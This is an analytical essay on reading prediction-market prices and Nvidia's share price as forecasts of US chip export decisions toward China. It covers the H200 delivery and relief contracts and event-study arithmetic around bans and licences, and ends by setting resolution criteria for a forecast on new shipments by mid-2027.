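No settlement notice from Kalshi appears to be public, so the outcome has to be inferred from the rules and the news. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described "minimal exports" to China in the July testimony, which suggests a Yes. But Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, says the shipments went to mainland China and Hong Kong. If every chip had stopped in Hong Kong, the testimony would have been true and the contract would still have been at No.

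The August report is much better evidence. Beijing had allowed small batches for ByteDance and Tencent into the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries the Reuters summary. The report could still be disputed, because the *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people, and a strict judge might not call that confirmation. Beijing also wanted the companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, and The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* openly expressed doubt about where these chips were. ClearMarket notes that the rules don't include a way to settle conflicts between sources.

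Yes is still very likely the right answer, because the rules require only one chip and one qualifying source. Kalshi probably settled the contract on or soon after 18 August, but a table of results should mark both the answer and the date as inferred. If the answer is Yes, the 7% price scores 0.86, the 79% price 0.04 and the 65% price 0.12.

#### Foresight, or one small order?

The 79% would have scored just as well if somebody had bought by mistake.

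There are at least three possible explanations for the jump. Somebody may have heard that Beijing was about to let chips in. A small order may have moved the price because the order book was almost empty, as in the invented example. Or somebody may have read the rules and noticed how little they required, an explanation that seems underrated. About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, seven months remained, and one chip was enough. The rules don't require the sale to be legal, so a credible report of a smuggled H200 in Shenzhen would arguably have counted. A price of 7% was probably too low all along for an event defined so broadly, and traders could have seen this without inside knowledge.

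The bid of 80 cents on 27 May is some evidence that the high price didn't come from a stray order. A stray order raises the last traded price, but the best bid usually stays near the old level. Somebody was still bidding 80 cents eight days later, and anyone who thought the probability was 7% could have sold to them at an expected profit of more than 70 cents a contract. The strength of this evidence depends on how many contracts the bidder wanted. If it was ten, the total expected profit was only about $7, and traders might well have ignored it.

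Kalshi's trade records for the day could settle much of this:

- A single purchase of a few dollars, with no trades at prices in between, would point to an empty book.
- A buyer who kept buying at 79 cents and above, after the cheap offers had gone, would look like someone with information or at least a firm opinion. Somebody testing the market would have stopped.
- Heavy selling at about 80 cents that failed to push the price down would be the best sign that the new level was a real consensus.
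- Similar jumps shortly before other unannounced Chinese decisions would point to a leak. One jump can't show this, particularly since the first known deliveries came weeks later.

Without those records, a forecaster can still put rough numbers on the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate was 30% before the jump. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the buyer was well informed, in which case the true probability is about 90%, and that otherwise the jump means nothing. The new estimate is

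0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42

A forecaster who copied the market would have gone to 79%, and one who dismissed it would have stayed at 30%. The 42% forecast is less accurate than 79% on this occasion, but it follows from those assumptions. Under the third explanation, the forecaster would instead need to reread the rules and check whether the 30% was an estimate of the right event.

### The relief contract of May 2026

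Polymarket's contract on relief from AI export restrictions was much more liquid. It would resolve Yes if Trump or the administration officially announced a relaxation of the restrictions on AI technology for China by 22 May. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* gives the price on the morning of 18 May as 10%, with 2 cents between bid and ask. The book held $16,100 of orders, and traders had exchanged $2,700 in the past day. Moving this price by 70 points would have taken thousands of dollars, and other traders were there to bet against the move.

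Orrery lists 68 large hourly price moves, including a fall of 67 points at 14:00 and another of 63 points at 15:00, both ending at 12 cents. For both to be real, the price would have had to climb back to about 75 cents in between. The same page shows the price down 1.5 points over the whole day. The hourly falls are almost certainly a data fault, so it would be wrong to say this market crashed from 79% to 12%. The dependable prices are the 10% on 18 May and those from the final trades.

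By the end, 385 traders had exchanged about $41,000 in 1,831 transactions, or about $106 a trader, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. More than half of that money, including the $2,023 purchase of No, changed hands after the morning of 18 May, so the final total makes the 10% price look better supported than it was at the time.

#### Did the clearances count?

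The traders were betting on a policy still in dispute, because Washington had just allowed a large sale of AI chips to China. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Reuters report that each cleared customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s. For about ten customers, that comes to up to roughly 750,000 chips, which loosens the controls more in practice than many formal announcements do.

The case for Yes is that the rules covered any "exemption, or other relief", and that Polymarket could rely on a consensus of credible reporting. Judging by the news items that Octagon AI lists, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also appears to have spoken publicly about the approvals, which would have been close to an official confirmation.

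The licences still didn't meet the rules, which required an announcement stating explicitly that the government would suspend, reduce or otherwise relax the restrictions. A licence granted under the January rule doesn't change that rule. Credible reporting could show that officials had made an announcement, but it couldn't replace one. The Commerce Department said little publicly about the licences. In July Kessler told Congress that the department had provided a confidential list of applications and declined to elaborate. The contract also required any announcement to come after the market opened, and it's unclear whether officials had already granted the licences by then.

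The traders evidently agreed, since the last trades were at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No. This contract also appears to have no public settlement notice, but it almost certainly settled as No, which gives the 10% price a score of 0.01.

As with Manifold's H20 market of August 2025, part of that 10% may have been a bet on how the wording would be interpreted, here on whether UMA token holders would accept the old clearances.

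### A law on chip licensing

Kalshi and Polymarket both listed markets on an AI-chip export licensing law in 2026. To resolve Yes, Polymarket's version, as Struct reproduces it, required a law that subjects chip exports to review by Congress and gives Congress a period in which to block them. The market's rules name the AI OVERWATCH Act as an example. According to Lawfare, that bill would create two tiers of congressional oversight, with the H200 in the first. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but was dropped from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The president had an obvious reason to oppose such a law, because it would limit his power to approve sales.

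One quote implied a 51% chance of the licensing law, the midpoint between a best bid of 16 cents and a best ask of 86. Polymarket's display rule would have hidden this midpoint because the spread was 70 cents, but anyone can calculate it from the two prices and publish it. Neither a person who thought the law had a 20% chance nor one who thought it had an 80% chance would have expected to profit by trading at these prices. The quote therefore rules out very little, and 51% represents traders' views no better than 25% or 75% would.

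In mid-May, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices were 10 points apart. Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* reports 24% on Kalshi and 34% on Polymarket, and its headline uses the average. That average had fallen from 42% in three days. Because it combines only two prices, a 26-point drop on one venue alone would have produced the same fall.

The 10-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket may not have been profitable to trade, because the quoted prices may be midpoints between bids and offers. A trader who could buy at those prices would pay 24 cents for Yes on Kalshi and 66 for No on Polymarket, or 90 cents for a pair that returns a dollar whatever Congress does. But if each venue had a 10-cent spread, Yes would cost 29 cents and No 71, leaving no profit even before fees. The gap could then have lasted until December even if no trader had misjudged the odds or overlooked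 a profit.

The two contracts may also cover different laws. The trader would lose both bets if Congress passed a bill that met only Polymarket's rules, and win both if the bill met only Kalshi's. In either case, the bets would not hedge each other.

The low volume undermines the price more than the gap does. Struct's page from June shows that four traders had exchanged $41 in eight transactions since the Polymarket contract opened, and $57 of orders were waiting. If this is the contract behind the 34%, at most $41 had been traded when that figure appeared in a headline. The relief contract's volume was also "41", but in thousands of dollars.

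| Quote | Headline figure | Range of belief it supports, before fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief contract, 18 May | 10% | About 9% to 11% |
| H200 delivery, 27 May | 80% | 80% to 86% |
| Licensing law, bid of 16 and ask of 86 | 51% | 16% to 86% |
| Licensing law, 15 May, both venues | 29% | At least 24% to 34%, and 19% to 39% if each spread was 10 cents |

The two May prices are the latest dated ones available for the licensing law. They are far too old to use in December, when the time left on the legislative calendar matters more than what traders thought in the spring.

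### Can a thin price still be right?

Defenders of small markets have a good reply to this. They argue that even a market with few traders can price a contract accurately if one of them knows better and is free to trade, because a badly wrong price gives that person a chance to profit. On this view, the move from 7% to 79% shows the market working as it should. Somebody noticed that the contract was too cheap and bought it, which gave everyone else a better forecast. The trade cost perhaps a few dozen dollars, and a committee of experts would have taken longer and cost more.

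This argument is right about the delivery contract if the buyer read the rules carefully. It also explains why forecasters can benefit from checking a thin market even when they shouldn't copy its price, since a strange price sometimes leads them to a fact or a clause they had missed.

Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price, though, unless the profit is worth the effort. Suppose someone was sure that the licensing law had only a 10% chance and found a bid of 16 cents. Even if all $57 of waiting orders had been bids at that price, they could have sold only about 356 contracts, for an expected profit of about $21, after putting up roughly $300 until the end of the year. Few people who understand congressional procedure would open a cryptocurrency account for that, so the price can stay wrong for months.

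The people who know most may also be unable to trade. According to Octagon AI's summary of the terms, Kalshi bars employees of the Source Agencies and anyone with material non-public information from trading the delivery contract. That excludes an Nvidia manager who is arranging a shipment and a reporter who has just confirmed it. The rule is sensible, but it means most corrections to the price have to come from people who interpret public facts better than others do. There may not be many such facts when the decision rests with a few officials in Beijing.

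Not everyone trades to make money. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes warnings from researchers that political actors and large traders may buy contracts to influence what the public expects. This is expensive in a deep market, because other traders bet against them until the price returns to where it was. In the invented order book above, it cost $15.79 to make the market show a 79% chance. That is very little money for a lobbyist who wants journalists to write that a chip law is likely or that sales to China are about to resume. There is no sign that anyone did this with the chip contracts, but no one could have ruled it out from their prices.

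Kalshi's contracts on the price of renting computing power give a little direct evidence of how its smaller markets perform. Two days before such a contract closed, its price typically differed from the closing price by about 10%, according to a July report by the research firm Allium, summarised in Fortune (2026). Some of that gap may have been real movement in rental prices, and a contract on a number differs from one on a yes-or-no event. Still, errors should be easiest to correct that close to the end, because traders tie up their money only briefly and most of the facts are known. The delivery contract had seven months left when its price jumped, so any error would have been much harder to correct.

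## Drawing a forecast out of Nvidia's share price

No forecasting site seems to have had a question open on the H20 before the April 2025 ban, but Nvidia's shares traded throughout. Investors trade billions of dollars' worth of them even on a quiet day, so a $15.79 order can't move the price by 70 points. But a share is a claim on the whole company. To get a probability from its price, a forecaster has to estimate how much the event mattered to shareholders and then remove the effect of everything else that moved the shares that day. Both steps are rough, and a small change in either can change the conclusion from investors being surprised to investors having mostly expected the event.

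### The formula

Suppose investors think Nvidia is worth *V* if it can go on selling a chip in China, and *V* − *L* if a ban stops the sales. *L* is the value a ban would destroy. If they give the ban a probability *p*, then before any news they will pay

*V* − *pL*

Once the ban arrives they will pay *V* − *L*. The shares therefore fall by the difference:

fall = (*V* − *pL*) − (*V* − *L*) = (1 − *p*)*L*

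which gives

*p* = 1 − fall / *L*

The more likely investors thought the ban was, the less the shares fall when it is announced. If *L* is $200 billion, a fall of $180 billion implies that investors had given the ban a 10% chance, and a fall of $100 billion implies 50%.

The same calculation works for good news. If lifting a ban would add *G* to the company's value and investors had expected this with probability *q*, its market value rises by (1 − *q*)*G* on the news, so *q* = 1 − rise / *G*.

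The formula assumes that an announced ban is permanent, which is a poor assumption for a government that reversed the H20 ban in three months. If investors think the ban has only a probability *r* of lasting, the fall is (*r* − *p*)*L*, and *p* = *r* − fall / *L*. With an *L* of $200 billion, a fall of $100 billion and an *r* of 80%, the implied probability is 30%, compared with 50% if the ban is assumed to be permanent.

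The estimate *p* also has no deadline, because shareholders lose money whether the ban comes next week or next spring. It therefore can't be compared directly with a forecast like Good Judgment Open's 10% on the A800, which was about one particular date.

### The H20 ban in April 2025

Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement after the market closed on Tuesday 15 April. The shares had closed at $112.20, valuing the company at about $2.74 trillion. On Wednesday they fell 6.9%, cutting the company's value by about $188 billion.

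Nvidia had warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and orders it could not cancel, and it later booked $4.5 billion. The fall in its market value was 34 times the $5.5 billion figure, so investors must have been reacting mainly to future sales, or to something other than the H20.

There was plenty of other news that Wednesday. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned about the effects of tariffs, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, reported weak orders. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.2%. The usual way to correct for the wider market's move is to calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's actual move minus its expected move. The expected move is the market's move multiplied by the share's *beta*, a measure of how far the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Nvidia's beta is probably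 nearer 2 than 1, though estimates depend on the period.

- With a beta of 1, the abnormal return is −4.6%, or about $127 billion.
- With a beta of 2, it is −2.4%, or about $65 billion.

Both figures probably overcorrect for the market's fall. Nvidia made up about 6% of the S&P 500, and AMD and other chip companies in the index fell on the same news, so the H20 ban caused part of the market's fall. Nvidia's initial drop of about 6%, or roughly $165 billion, avoids some of this problem because it came in after-hours trading on Tuesday, before Powell spoke. However, after-hours trading is thin, and first reactions can overshoot.

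*L* is harder to estimate than the fall. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and most of it probably came from the H20. In the next quarter, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in sales the quarter after that. Together these come to about $15 billion over two quarters, or $30 billion a year. Suppose that half of each dollar of sales was profit after tax, and that investors valued Nvidia as a whole at about 24 times its annual profit.

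| What the ban cost Nvidia | *L* | *p* from the raw fall ($188bn) | *p* with a beta of 1 ($127bn) | *p* with a beta of 2 ($65bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17bn of sales a year for seven years, after which Huawei would have taken the market anyway | $60bn | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| $17bn a year, valued like the rest of Nvidia | About $200bn | 6% | 37% | 67% |
| $30bn a year, valued like the rest of Nvidia | $360bn | 48% | 65% | 82% |

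"Impossible" means the fall was larger than *L*, which would make the probability negative. Either the ban cost more than *L*, or investors were also reacting to something else, such as a greater risk of further controls.

The middle row alone ranges from 6% to 67%. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the market-implied probability of an H20 ban has chosen a beta and a value for *L*, probably without saying so. The bottom row also uses hindsight, because Nvidia did not publish the figures behind the $30 billion until 28 May.

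A low number fits the news better, since NPR had reported six days earlier that officials had dropped the plan. But a forecaster who chooses it for that reason is relying on the report rather than the share price.

#### The July reversal as a cross-check

On 15 July, the first trading day after Nvidia announced its H20 assurances, its shares rose 4.0%, adding about $162 billion to its market value. The S&P 500 fell slightly, so the abnormal rise, assuming a beta of 1, was $178 billion. This implies that investors had given the reversal about an 11% chance if *G* was $200 billion, or 51% if it was $360 billion.

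July's figures don't put a reliable lower limit on the April probability, because Nvidia's market value grew by 46% in between and investors would presumably have paid more in July for the same sales. A probability can't be below zero, so lifting the ban must have been worth at least $178 billion in July. If imposing it had cost the same amount, the April fall of $127 billion would imply a probability of at least 29%. But at April's valuation, the $178 billion becomes $122 billion, which is less than the April fall, so the calculation no longer gives a lower limit above zero.

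#### Was there a leak?

Nvidia's shares fell 1.9% from the close on 9 April, the day the company received the private notice, to the close on 15 April, while the S&P 500 fell 1.1%. The difference does not suggest a leak, and if people who knew about the notice were selling, they sold too little to visibly affect the price.

Nvidia's share price doesn't show how investors reacted to NPR's H20 story, which came out on 9 April, because Trump paused most of his new tariffs that afternoon. Nvidia rose nearly 19% that day, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

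### Returns around the chip decisions

The next table shows the first trading day on which investors could react to each decision. The abnormal returns use betas of 1 and 2 and are rounded only at the end. The figures up to 2025 are calculated from daily closing prices. Those for 16 November 2026 come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026), and those for 17 November come from Newsday's *Wall Street shakes again* (2026). For 18 November, Nvidia's fall comes from Choe's *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026), and the index figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

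| Date | Event | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal, beta 1 | Abnormal, beta 2 | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 Oct 2023 | BIS announces the rule that covers the A800 | −4.7% | 0.0% | −4.7% | −4.7% | Strong retail sales push up bond yields |
| 13 Jan 2025 | BIS releases the diffusion rule | −2.0% | +0.2% | −2.1% | −2.3% | The press had reported the plan days earlier |
| 16 Apr 2025 | H20 ban | −6.9% | −2.2% | −4.6% | −2.4% | Powell on tariffs; weak ASML orders |
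| 7 May 2025 | First report that the diffusion rule will go | +3.1% | +0.4% | +2.7% | +2.2% | Federal Reserve decision |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the rescission | +5.6% | +0.7% | +4.9% | +4.2% | Nvidia announces a large Saudi sale |
| 15 Jul 2025 | H20 assurances | +4.0% | −0.4% | +4.4% | +4.8% | Inflation figures |
| 11 Aug 2025 | Trump confirms the 15% payment | −0.4% | −0.3% | −0.1% | +0.1% | Little |
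| 8 Dec 2025 | Reports that Washington will allow the H200 | +1.7% | −0.3% | +2.1% | +2.4% | Federal Reserve meeting that week |
| 9 Dec 2025 | First session after Trump's announcement | −0.3% | −0.1% | −0.2% | −0.1% | The same |
| 16 Nov 2026 | First session after the remote-access rule | −4.1% | −1.9% | −2.2% | −0.3% | AI sell-off; uncertainty about Huang |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Session before Nvidia's results | −0.4% | −1.0% | +0.6% | +1.7% | Huang offers to return |
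| 18 Nov 2026 | First session after the results and the halt in China shipments | −2.9% | −0.2% | −2.7% | −2.4% | Federal Reserve minutes |

Nvidia's abnormal return is often 2% in either direction on days with no policy news, so several of these reactions might be ordinary variation. The October 2023 reaction is the clearest of the large ones because the market as a whole did not move. The July 2025 reaction is nearly as clear.

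The 7 May return is the right one for measuring the reaction to the end of the diffusion rule, because Bloomberg reported the plan that day. It is roughly half the size of the 13 May return, which almost certainly wasn't a strong reaction to the rule's end. The official announcement on 13 May contained little that investors didn't know, and on the same day Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi AI company, while Trump was visiting Riyadh.

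The August figure is roughly what a forecaster should expect. A 15% payment on $17 billion of sales is about $2.6 billion a year. Even valued at 24 times the lost profit, that is only about 1% of Nvidia's market value at the time. The shares' lack of movement on 11 August therefore doesn't show whether investors had foreseen the payment, were surprised by it, or didn't care.

The online news outlet Semafor reported the H200 decision during trading on 8 December, and Trump confirmed it after the close. Nvidia's abnormal rise in market value that day was about $92 billion, assuming a beta of 1. If H200 sales were worth $200 billion to Nvidia, the rise implies that investors had already given the decision a 54% chance. But if investors thought Beijing was as likely as not to keep the chips out, American permission was worth only $100 billion, and the same rise implies a prior probability of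 8%. The formula can't distinguish investors who expected the decision from investors who didn't but doubted that it would lead to sales, a doubt that Beijing's later actions partly bore out.

### October 2025: Blackwell and the meeting with Xi

In late October 2025 Nvidia's shares reached a record on hopes that Washington would let it sell China its Blackwell chips, which are much faster than the H200. Trump was touring Asia and about to meet Xi in South Korea. On 29 October he told reporters, "We'll be speaking about Blackwells," and called the chip "super duper". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Soars as Trump Fuels Hopes of China Blackwell Sales* (2025) reported that the rise that followed made Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion.

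A day later, after meeting Xi, Trump said they had not discussed approving Blackwell sales. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that they talked about Nvidia's access to China in general, and that Trump expected the company to continue its own talks with Beijing.

The closing prices come from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*.

| Date in October 2025 | Close | Nvidia | S&P 500 | News |
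| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 27 | $191.49 | +2.8% | +1.2% | Hopes of a US–China trade deal |
| Tuesday 28 | $201.03 | +5.0% | +0.2% | Huang speaks at Nvidia's conference in Washington |
| Wednesday 29 | $207.04 | +3.0% | 0.0% | Trump says he will discuss Blackwell |
| Thursday 30 | $202.89 | −2.0% | −1.0% | Trump says he did not |
| Friday 31 | $202.49 | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

Wednesday's close was the highest of the year, according to the price history page *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025*. Not all of the climb looks like a bet on China. The shares had closed at $186.26 the Friday before, and about 70% of the rise from there to Wednesday's close came on Monday and Tuesday. Tuesday's jump was the largest of the week. That day, Huang said Nvidia had about $500 billion of orders for Blackwell and its successor, which was news unrelated to Xi.

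Wednesday's gain does look like a response to Trump. The shares opened at $207.98, with the entire gain already in place, and drifted slightly lower by the close. That timing fits remarks he made in Asia overnight, New York time, although investors had also had the night to think about Huang's orders.

Huang had estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. On the same rough assumptions as for the H20, access to all of it would be worth about $600 billion to Nvidia's shareholders. The shares gained about $146 billion on Wednesday. If all of that came from Trump's remark, investors had raised the probability of Blackwell sales by 24 percentage points, a large increase given that Trump had only promised to bring the subject up. The shares lost about $101 billion on Thursday, equivalent to a drop of 17 points.

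Even the cause of that reversal is uncertain. The S&P 500 fell 1% on Thursday, and Meta, one of Nvidia's largest customers, lost 11% after its quarterly results. Assuming a beta of 2, the market's fall accounts for Nvidia's entire loss that day, leaving an abnormal return of zero. A headline attributing the loss to Trump's not raising the subject may be right, but the price would have been much the same if investors had not cared.

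The record high was a poor forecast of Blackwell sales, since the January 2026 rule didn't allow them. It was a fairly good forecast that Washington was about to loosen its controls, because Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later. A contract would have had to specify which of the two it covered. The shares had no such terms, so investors who bought on Wednesday and those who sold can both claim to have been right.

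The Wednesday price wasn't a mistake just because the meeting came to nothing. The chance that the president will allow a chip goes up when he says he will discuss it, and comes down again if he then says he didn't. A good forecaster would also have raised and then lowered the estimate, though perhaps by less than the shares moved. Someone who recorded the price on Wednesday evening would have drawn quite a different forecast of the same policy from someone who waited one more day.

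### Why China news came to move the shares less

From August 2025 Nvidia left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its quarterly outlook. Investors who did the same were valuing the company as if the ban were in force. In the formula, *p* was close to 1, so the fall on bad news, (1 − *p*)*L*, was close to zero because the share price already excluded the value a ban would remove.

In 2026 good news could still lift Nvidia's shares, but new restrictions could do little to lower them. A small reaction to a new restriction was therefore no evidence that investors had expected it, though a large reaction to a new licence would still have suggested that it surprised them.

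Nvidia was also growing quickly outside China. China provided about 13% of its revenue in the fiscal year before the H20 ban, but licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion were about 2% of the revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's November 2026 outlook was for revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, with no data-centre computing revenue from China. That 3% is $3.9 billion, well above the previous quarter's licensed sales. The next quarter also contains an extra week, which should add about $9 billion, so the length of the quarter was more useful than news from BIS for predicting Nvidia's next results.

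If the licensed sales had continued at $2.4 billion a quarter, they would have been worth about $115 billion under the same generous valuation as before, or 3% of Nvidia's market value of around $3.5 trillion. The equivalent figure for the H20 in April 2025 was 7%. If investors expected the sales to last only a few years, the effect would have been nearer 1%, which is too small to detect in a single day's return.

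This argument has limits, because some investors surely included China sales in their valuations anyway, as the December 2025 rise suggests. Nobody outside those investment firms knows how much value they assigned, so nobody can say how much further the shares could have fallen.

### November 2026

Nvidia's share price is very poor evidence of how investors judged the remote-access rule or the end of H200 shipments, because the effects of several events are hard to separate. Within two weeks, Nvidia lost its chief executive, published its results, stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, reportedly came under investigation by its financial regulator, and got its chief executive back.

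Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November. Almazora (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* that the shares were down 11.9% shortly before trading opened, on top of about $600 billion already lost that week. That afternoon, 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026) reported them up 8.8%, but it measured from the opening price of $151, which already included the drop. If the shares opened about 11.9% down, the previous close was about $171, and at $164.34 they were still roughly 4% lower on the day. A table that used the 8.8% figure would wrongly show a positive reaction to the resignation.

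BIS released the remote-access rule on the Sunday, and Nvidia fell 4.1% on Monday. The rule limits where Nvidia's chips can go, so it could plausibly explain the fall, but Xinhua also notes that CNBC had reported that the board was not considering bringing Huang back, and that investors were selling AI shares generally. AMD fell 5.6%, and Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each fell more than 6%. Nvidia did better than most chipmakers, and its abnormal return, assuming a beta of 2, was about zero. Comparing Nvidia with AMD doesn't isolate the rule's effect either, since the rule restricts AMD's chips too. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) points out that Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, so investors may also have wondered how long the rule would last.

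Tuesday's change in the share price can't be used to judge the results or the halt in shipments because Nvidia published both after the close. The shares swung between small gains and a loss of 3.7% before ending down 0.4%, according to Newsday. Huang said on social media the same day that he would return if the board wanted him.

Wednesday is the only day on which the shares might have reacted to the halt. According to Xinhua, Nvidia's revenue had beaten Wall Street's expectation by about $7 billion, its outlook was about $5 billion above expectations, and the shares rose at first. They then fell and ended 2.9% lower. One could argue that such strong results should have lifted the shares, so something else must have pulled them down. That might have been the halt, but it might equally have been the chief executive's absence or minutes showing that the Federal Reserve was likely to raise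 interest rates.

On Friday 20 November the shares fell 14%, to $125.53. Reuters had reported that enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia (Ma, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3% (Radar Digital, *Nasdaq falls 5.3% and Nvidia plunges 14% after news about SEC*, 2026).

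The board reinstated Huang on the Monday, a decision Bomey called stunning in *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated* (2026). Nvidia's shares closed up 31%, at $164.50 (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*, 2026). The S&P 500 rose 4.8% that day (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Up 4.8%*, 2026), so Nvidia's abnormal return was between 21% and 26%. The company gained about $940 billion in market value, roughly eight times the generous estimate of the value of all its licensed sales to China.

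Minute-by-minute prices could show whether the shares dropped on the Tuesday evening when Kress mentioned the halt. But price data cannot separate the effect of news about Huang from the effect of news about export policy. Huang had lobbied for the H20 and the H200 in person, so his resignation and return were also news about export policy. Trump said he would like to see Huang make "a big apology and go back", according to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. Better odds of future chip licences could account for a tenth of the 31% rise or none of it.

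### Event studies and paired contracts

Economists usually measure a policy's effect on share prices by studying many companies at once, in what is called an event study. Unrelated news about one company then tends to cancel out unrelated news about another.

In the best-known event study on export controls, Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers Washington had placed under controls. In the weeks after the announcements, the suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of about −2.5%, and their combined loss of market value was about $130 billion. The researchers could detect a move of that size because they averaged over many suppliers, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in Nvidia's shares on a single day.

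Their result doesn't give a probability, and it has a gap similar to the one in the April calculation. An abnormal return measures (1 − *p*)*L*, so if investors had given the controls about a 50% chance, the true cost was about twice the measured one. A forecaster trying to find *p* therefore needs an estimate of *L*, which an event study of controls can't provide without already knowing *p*.

Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz have worked on getting round this by taking *p* from a prediction market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz used a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power by a set date. They compared its daily price with share and oil prices in the months before the 2003 Iraq war. A rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of war coincided with a fall of about 1.5% in the S&P 500, so investors appeared to expect a war to cost shareholders around 15%.

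The three economists also studied the day of the 2004 presidential election. Early exit polls wrongly favoured John Kerry, and the vote count then favoured George W. Bush. A contract on Bush's re-election fell and recovered within hours, and share prices moved with it. So much of the news in those hours was about the election that the researchers could attribute most of the share price movement to it.

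For Nvidia, the calculation would be a regression:

Nvidia's return = *a* + *b* × market return + *λ* × change in the contract's price + everything else

*λ* is the share of Nvidia's value that depends on the event. A *λ* of −0.03 would mean that the share price falls 3% when the probability of a ban goes from zero to one. A forecaster could then calculate *L* without guessing at sales, margins or what Huawei will do.

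The chip contracts traded far too little for this regression to work. If a contract doesn't trade between Monday and Thursday, its price can't reflect how Tuesday's news changed the odds, and the regression will show no connection even where there is one.

More trading would not have been enough anyway. Suppose a busy contract moves by about 3 percentage points on a typical day, Nvidia's shares move 2% for unrelated reasons, and the event is worth 3% of the company. The uncertainty in *λ* after 100 trading days is about

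0.02 / (0.03 × √100) ≈ 0.067

which is more than twice the effect the forecaster wants to measure. Getting the uncertainty down to half the effect would take nearly 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. BIS would have rewritten the rule several times by then.

The election-day approach is more promising because it uses one large move instead of years of small ones. If a contract went from 10% to 90% within an hour, the same event would move Nvidia by about 2.4%, and unrelated news doesn't usually move the shares that far in an hour. The best-traded chip contract, Polymarket's on export relief, had only 10 points left to lose in its final days, which would have moved the shares by at most about 0.3%. The H200 delivery contract jumped by 72 points, but nobody knows the hour it happened or whether it meant anything, and the arrival of one H200 in mainland China is worth almost nothing to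 a shareholder.

Using this method on the next big chip decision would require a contract on an event that matters to Nvidia's profits, such as licensed sales above $5 billion in a year, with enough traders to keep its price current. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to have had such a contract.

### Shares or contracts?

| | Nvidia's shares | Prediction-market contracts on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
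| Speed | Seconds to minutes when the market is open, but little or no trading at weekends | Open around the clock, though a thin market can take days to react |
| Money at stake | About $64 billion traded on 29 October 2025 | About $41,000 over the whole life of the relief contract |
| Clarity of the event | None, because the price covers everything that affects the company | Good if the criteria are good |
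| Freedom from other news | Poor, and very poor in November 2026 | Good, apart from disputes over wording |
| Coverage | Every decision, including those nobody thought to ask about | Only what somebody has listed |

The two sums aren't really comparable, because hardly any of that $64 billion was bet on export controls, as all the money in the relief contract was. Still, a single investment fund with good contacts in Washington can bet more on its opinion by trading Nvidia's shares than all of Polymarket's chip traders combined, so it would be strange for the fund to use Polymarket instead.

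Prediction markets have the advantage of being open at weekends, when officials sometimes make announcements. BIS released the remote-access rule on a Sunday, and anyone holding a relevant contract could have traded on it at once. By the time shareholders could respond in Monday's regular session, they had also read a weekend of stories about Huang.

Where a contract exists and has a narrow spread, its price is a better starting point for a probability than the formula's estimate from Nvidia's share price. The share price is more useful as a warning that the forecaster has missed something. If Nvidia falls 5% on a quiet afternoon, AMD falls too and the rest of the market doesn't move, somebody has probably heard something about chips, and it is worth finding out what before looking at *L*.

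## Building a forecast of the next change

The forecast below estimates how likely Nvidia is, after its halt in November 2026, to confirm new licensed shipments of data-centre chips to mainland China by 30 June 2027. It uses information public on 5 December 2026. The probabilities for the separate steps are illustrative, not measured, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

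### Writing the criteria first

- The question resolves Yes if Nvidia confirms by 30 June 2027 that it has shipped at least one licensed data-centre chip to a customer in mainland China, and the chip left after 5 December 2026.
- A confirmation is a securities filing, a press release, an earnings call or a named executive speaking on the record. A newspaper report from unnamed sources doesn't count, however good it is.
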